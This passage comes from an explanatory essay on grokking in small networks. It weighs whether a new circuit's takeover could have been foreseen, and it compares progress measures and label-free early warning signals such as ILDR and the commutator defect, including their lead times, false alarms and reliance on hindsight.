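Statements about particular weights would become outdated even without a transition. Weight decay in this run shrinks weights by 0.1% per step, so a weight that the training loss does not sustain falls to 37% of its original size after 1,000 steps and to 0.03% after 8,000.

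Statements about the representation might do better than the table suggests. Varma and colleagues remark that the key frequencies tend to be the ones that were strongest in the initial weights. If so, a list of the strongest frequencies at step 1,000 could have been partly right, though the analyst would have had little reason to think the list important.

The statement that attention carries information about both numbers to the equals sign would be true at all three checkpoints. But the network's design guarantees this, so it hardly counts as a finding.

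The run therefore supports the premise that a new circuit takes over, at least as the mechanism the network uses. It seems to contradict the premise that the transition could not have been foreseen, because the new circuit was measurable at step 5,000.

### The hindsight objection

An analyst at step 5,000 could not have computed these two losses, because they require the key frequencies of the finished network. According to *Understanding AI from the Inside*, researchers typically work out the completed mechanism first, derive a *progress measure* from it (a number that changes smoothly as the mechanism forms), and then apply the measure to earlier checkpoints.

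The objection is weaker than it looks for modular addition, because Nanda and colleagues mention a version of excluded loss that needs no list of key frequencies. It is the highest loss obtained by removing each of the 56 frequencies in turn. They say the resulting curves are broadly similar.

This version still requires knowing that the network will use waves to add, which Nanda and colleagues learned by taking apart a finished network. But the analyzed network need not be the one being monitored. Someone who had analyzed one of their five runs could have monitored the other four during training, even though each run settled on different frequencies. Nanda and colleagues similarly suggest that measures for large models could come from studying smaller ones.

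That would help with capabilities that some earlier network already has. But when no network has yet shown a capability, there is no finished mechanism to study, and that is when a warning would be most valuable.

Even an analyst who knows the full rule may get almost no warning of the transition. Lin and Wang (2026), in *Mapping the Emergence of Regularization-Driven Dynamics in Grokking*, trained networks to judge whether two numbers from 0 to 47 have the same parity. On a grid of all pairs, the right answers form a checkerboard, so a restricted loss can keep only that pattern. In the four runs they checked, test accuracy stayed near chance for thousands of epochs after the networks fitted their training data, and the restricted loss began to fall only about 50 epochs before the test loss did.

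Researchers found an earlier change by varying the weight decay during training. At many points, they raised or lowered it for 500 epochs, restored it, and continued training until the network generalized. Early in training, the size of the adjustment had no consistent effect on when the network generalized. Starting about 4,000 epochs before the network reached 90% test accuracy, larger increases made it generalize sooner and larger decreases made it generalize later. These late adjustments also had less influence than earlier ones on which solution the network reached.

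So the network's course may be largely settled long before any sign of it appears in the restricted loss. But this experiment cannot provide advance warning, because researchers learn the effect of each change only after the altered network has generalized. Lin and Wang trained 3,310 altered copies for one example run. They also chose runs with a long plateau and a sharp rise, and only 177 of their 1,000 initial runs reached 95% test accuracy. The method depends on measuring when a network generalizes, so it cannot be used to predict whether one will.

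### Knowing that it is coming, but not when

A circuit that has begun to form may still not take over for a long time, as happened in the main run. Nanda and colleagues acknowledge they "lack a general notion of criticality" that would let them predict the timing.

The delay law of Truong and colleagues also depends on hindsight, because it uses the parameter norm after grokking. Researchers can know that norm in advance only from finished runs of the same experiment.

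*The Weight Norm Sets the Grokking Timescale* (2026) reports that holding the weight norm high delays grokking instead of preventing it, and that some apparent failures were runs that ended too soon. The norm changed the time to grok by a factor of about 19, compared with about 2 for the learning rate. This affects any test of a warning signal, because a warning counted as a false alarm at step 20,000 might have proved correct if the run had continued to step 200,000.

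### Warning signals that need no known algorithm

Other researchers have looked for signals that don't depend on knowing what the network will learn. *Predicting Grokking Long Before it Happens* (2023) used oscillations in the training loss over the first 400 steps to predict whether a network would grok. *Information-Theoretic Progress Measures reveal Grokking is an Emergent Phase Transition* (2024) measured synergy, the information that neurons carry together but not separately. *Tracing the Path to Grokking* (2025) switched off random neurons and found that, shortly before grokking, test accuracy depended more on which ones were off.

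A 2026 measure comes with more detailed lead times. Golwala (2026), in *ILDR*, takes the internal values just before the output layer for unseen examples and groups them by correct answer. The measure is

ILDR = average squared distance between group centres / average squared distance of examples from their own group's centre

The measure rises when examples with the same answer move closer together and those with different answers move farther apart. Golwala flags a network when the measure exceeds 2.5 times its value at step 3,000, and counts the network as having grokked when it reaches 95% accuracy on unseen examples.

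On multiplication modulo 97, the flag appeared before grokking with all eight random seeds, by 950 steps on average. These runs grokked between steps 4,200 and 5,900. But the parameter norm passed its threshold about 450 steps after grokking.

Xu's signal, the *commutator defect*, needs no test data. It measures whether the order of two training steps matters. Starting from the same weights, one copy of the network trains on batch A and then on batch B, and another copy does the reverse. Then

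defect = ‖θ_AB − θ_BA‖ / (‖ηg_A‖ · ‖ηg_B‖)

where θ_AB and θ_BA are the two sets of final weights, g_A and g_B are the gradients on the two batches, and η is the step size. If the gradient on one batch does not change after a step on the other, the order makes no difference and the defect is zero. Xu raises a flag when the defect exceeds both 20 and ten times its early value.

Xu tested this on SCAN, where a network translates commands such as "jump twice" into sequences of actions, and on counting how many brackets are open at each point in a string.

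| Signal | Task | Grokking runs with an early flag | Lead as a share of the time to grok |
|---|---|---|---|
| ILDR (Golwala) | Multiplication modulo 97 | 8 of 8 | 9–24% |
| ILDR | Division modulo 97 | 1 of 1 | 32% |
| ILDR | Permutations of five objects | 1 of 1 | 73% |
| Commutator defect (Xu) | SCAN | 11 of 12 | 44–97% |
| Commutator defect | Open brackets | 14 or 15 of 15 (the paper gives both) | 17–98% |

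The parameter norm also gave a lead of 62% on the permutation task, so ILDR's result there is less distinctive than it looks. Golwala also varied the amount of training data for multiplication. With 20% of the table, ILDR's signal came 3,400 steps before grokking. With 40% it came 500 steps after, and with 50% it came at the same time, though by then there was little delay left to predict.

Some of ILDR's shorter leads may not be warnings. Golwala measures the lead to the point where test accuracy reaches 95%, and accuracy can start rising well before that. In a separate set of five runs, accuracy 200 steps after the flag ranged from 7% to 99%. In the 99% run, anyone watching test accuracy would probably have noticed the change at about the same time as the flag. Since ILDR needs labelled examples from outside the training set, its user could also watch test accuracy.

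The commutator defect often gives a much longer lead but says little about timing. In two SCAN runs with the same learning rate, the flag came at step 1,500. One of these networks grokked at step 4,000 and the other at step 16,000. Xu fits the leads on SCAN with the formula

lead ≈ 0.149 · t^1.18

where t is the step at which the network groks. A forecaster doesn't know t, and for any t above about 39,000 the formula gives a lead longer than the run up to that point. One of the SCAN runs took 115,000 steps.

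### False alarms

A signal that precedes every case of grokking has limited use if it also appears in networks that never grok. Golwala tested no such networks, so ILDR's false-alarm rate is unknown. Xu reports that the commutator defect grew 30- to 50-fold in modular-arithmetic networks that did not grok, which would meet the tenfold part of the rule for raising a flag.

*Spectral Entropy Collapse as a Phase Transition in Delayed Generalisation* (2026) gives a clearer example. Its signal is an entropy that falls as the network's representation concentrates on fewer directions. In transformers, this fall closely tracked the formation of waves before grokking. In a multilayer perceptron, the entropy also fell, but no waves formed and the network did not grok. Telling the two cases apart required checking for waves, so an analyst would still have needed to know the algorithm.

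*Distributional Spectral Diagnostics for Localizing Grokking Transitions* (2026) reports both lead times and false alarms, using five new runs that grokked and 12 that did not. High readings also appeared in networks that never grokked, so its rule is based on a sustained relative rise instead of a fixed level. A lower threshold gave earlier warnings but more false alarms. The false-alarm rate is a rough estimate because it comes from only 12 runs.

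*Capability Emergence Can Be Forecast* (2026) goes further and tries to predict the timing for each random seed, with a range of uncertainty and a controlled false-alarm rate. Its forecasts use the parameter norm and the timing of changes in the representation. A simpler, label-free signal in the same study failed when the researchers retested it, which is a good reason to be cautious about signals that nobody has tested on fresh runs.

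*Learned Structure Shows Up Earlier in the Task's Own Basis* (2026) withdraws an earlier claim that a kind of synchronization between waves causes grokking. The experiment behind that claim changed the weight decay after the waves synchronized, but never changed the synchronization itself. The paper also withdraws the claim that synchronization was the earliest available predictor, since memorization comes before it and synchronization predicts the time of grokking poorly.

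Golwala's intervention has much the same weakness. Cutting the weight decay to a tenth when the flag appeared delayed grokking from about step 5,600 to step 16,300, and cutting the learning rate to a tenth left two of three networks ungrokked at step 20,000. Golwala treats this as suggestive evidence that ILDR tracks a condition for generalizing. But these changes would probably slow grokking at other times too, and Golwala did not test the same cuts earlier or later. The results do show that the flag does not guarantee the transition, since changing the training settings can still postpone it.

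A signal chosen to detect one transition may also fail to detect the next. *Late-Stage Generalization Collapse in Grokking* found that the parameter norm and several other measures tracked the arrival of generalization but not its later loss. The paper's own signal is the presence of abnormally large patterns that remain after shuffling the entries of a weight matrix, which can be checked without training or test data.

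General signals don't require an analysis of the network's algorithm, but they are also harder to interpret than measures built from a known one. Chou and colleagues acknowledge this limit for their measures of representation and readout. An analyst who saw such a signal at step 5,000 would learn that the network was changing, but not that it was learning to add using waves.

Even so, that could be enough to keep a description from going out of date unnoticed, because the analyst would only need to know when to look again. A false alarm would lead to one unnecessary analysis. For this purpose, a signal that misses few transitions is more useful than one that predicts their timing precisely. Missed transitions are easier to count in small networks, where researchers can run hundreds of copies, than in a large model that its developer trains once.

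### How much the main run can support

*Understanding AI from the Inside* notes that researchers have seen grokking almost only in closed domains, though language models have shown conceptually similar behaviour. The main run has only one table to learn, so the analyst at step 5,000 at least knew which capability to look for.

Looking back on the work, Nanda is proud of it but thinks people often overrate it. He thinks its main contribution was proving that researchers can recover a nontrivial, unexpected algorithm from a trained network. He finds the algorithm itself, and the explanation of how and why grokking happens, much less interesting. He also points out that a small model trained on a clean task was unusually easy to analyze, that real models are much more complicated, and that even this one has details he and his colleagues did not fully understand.
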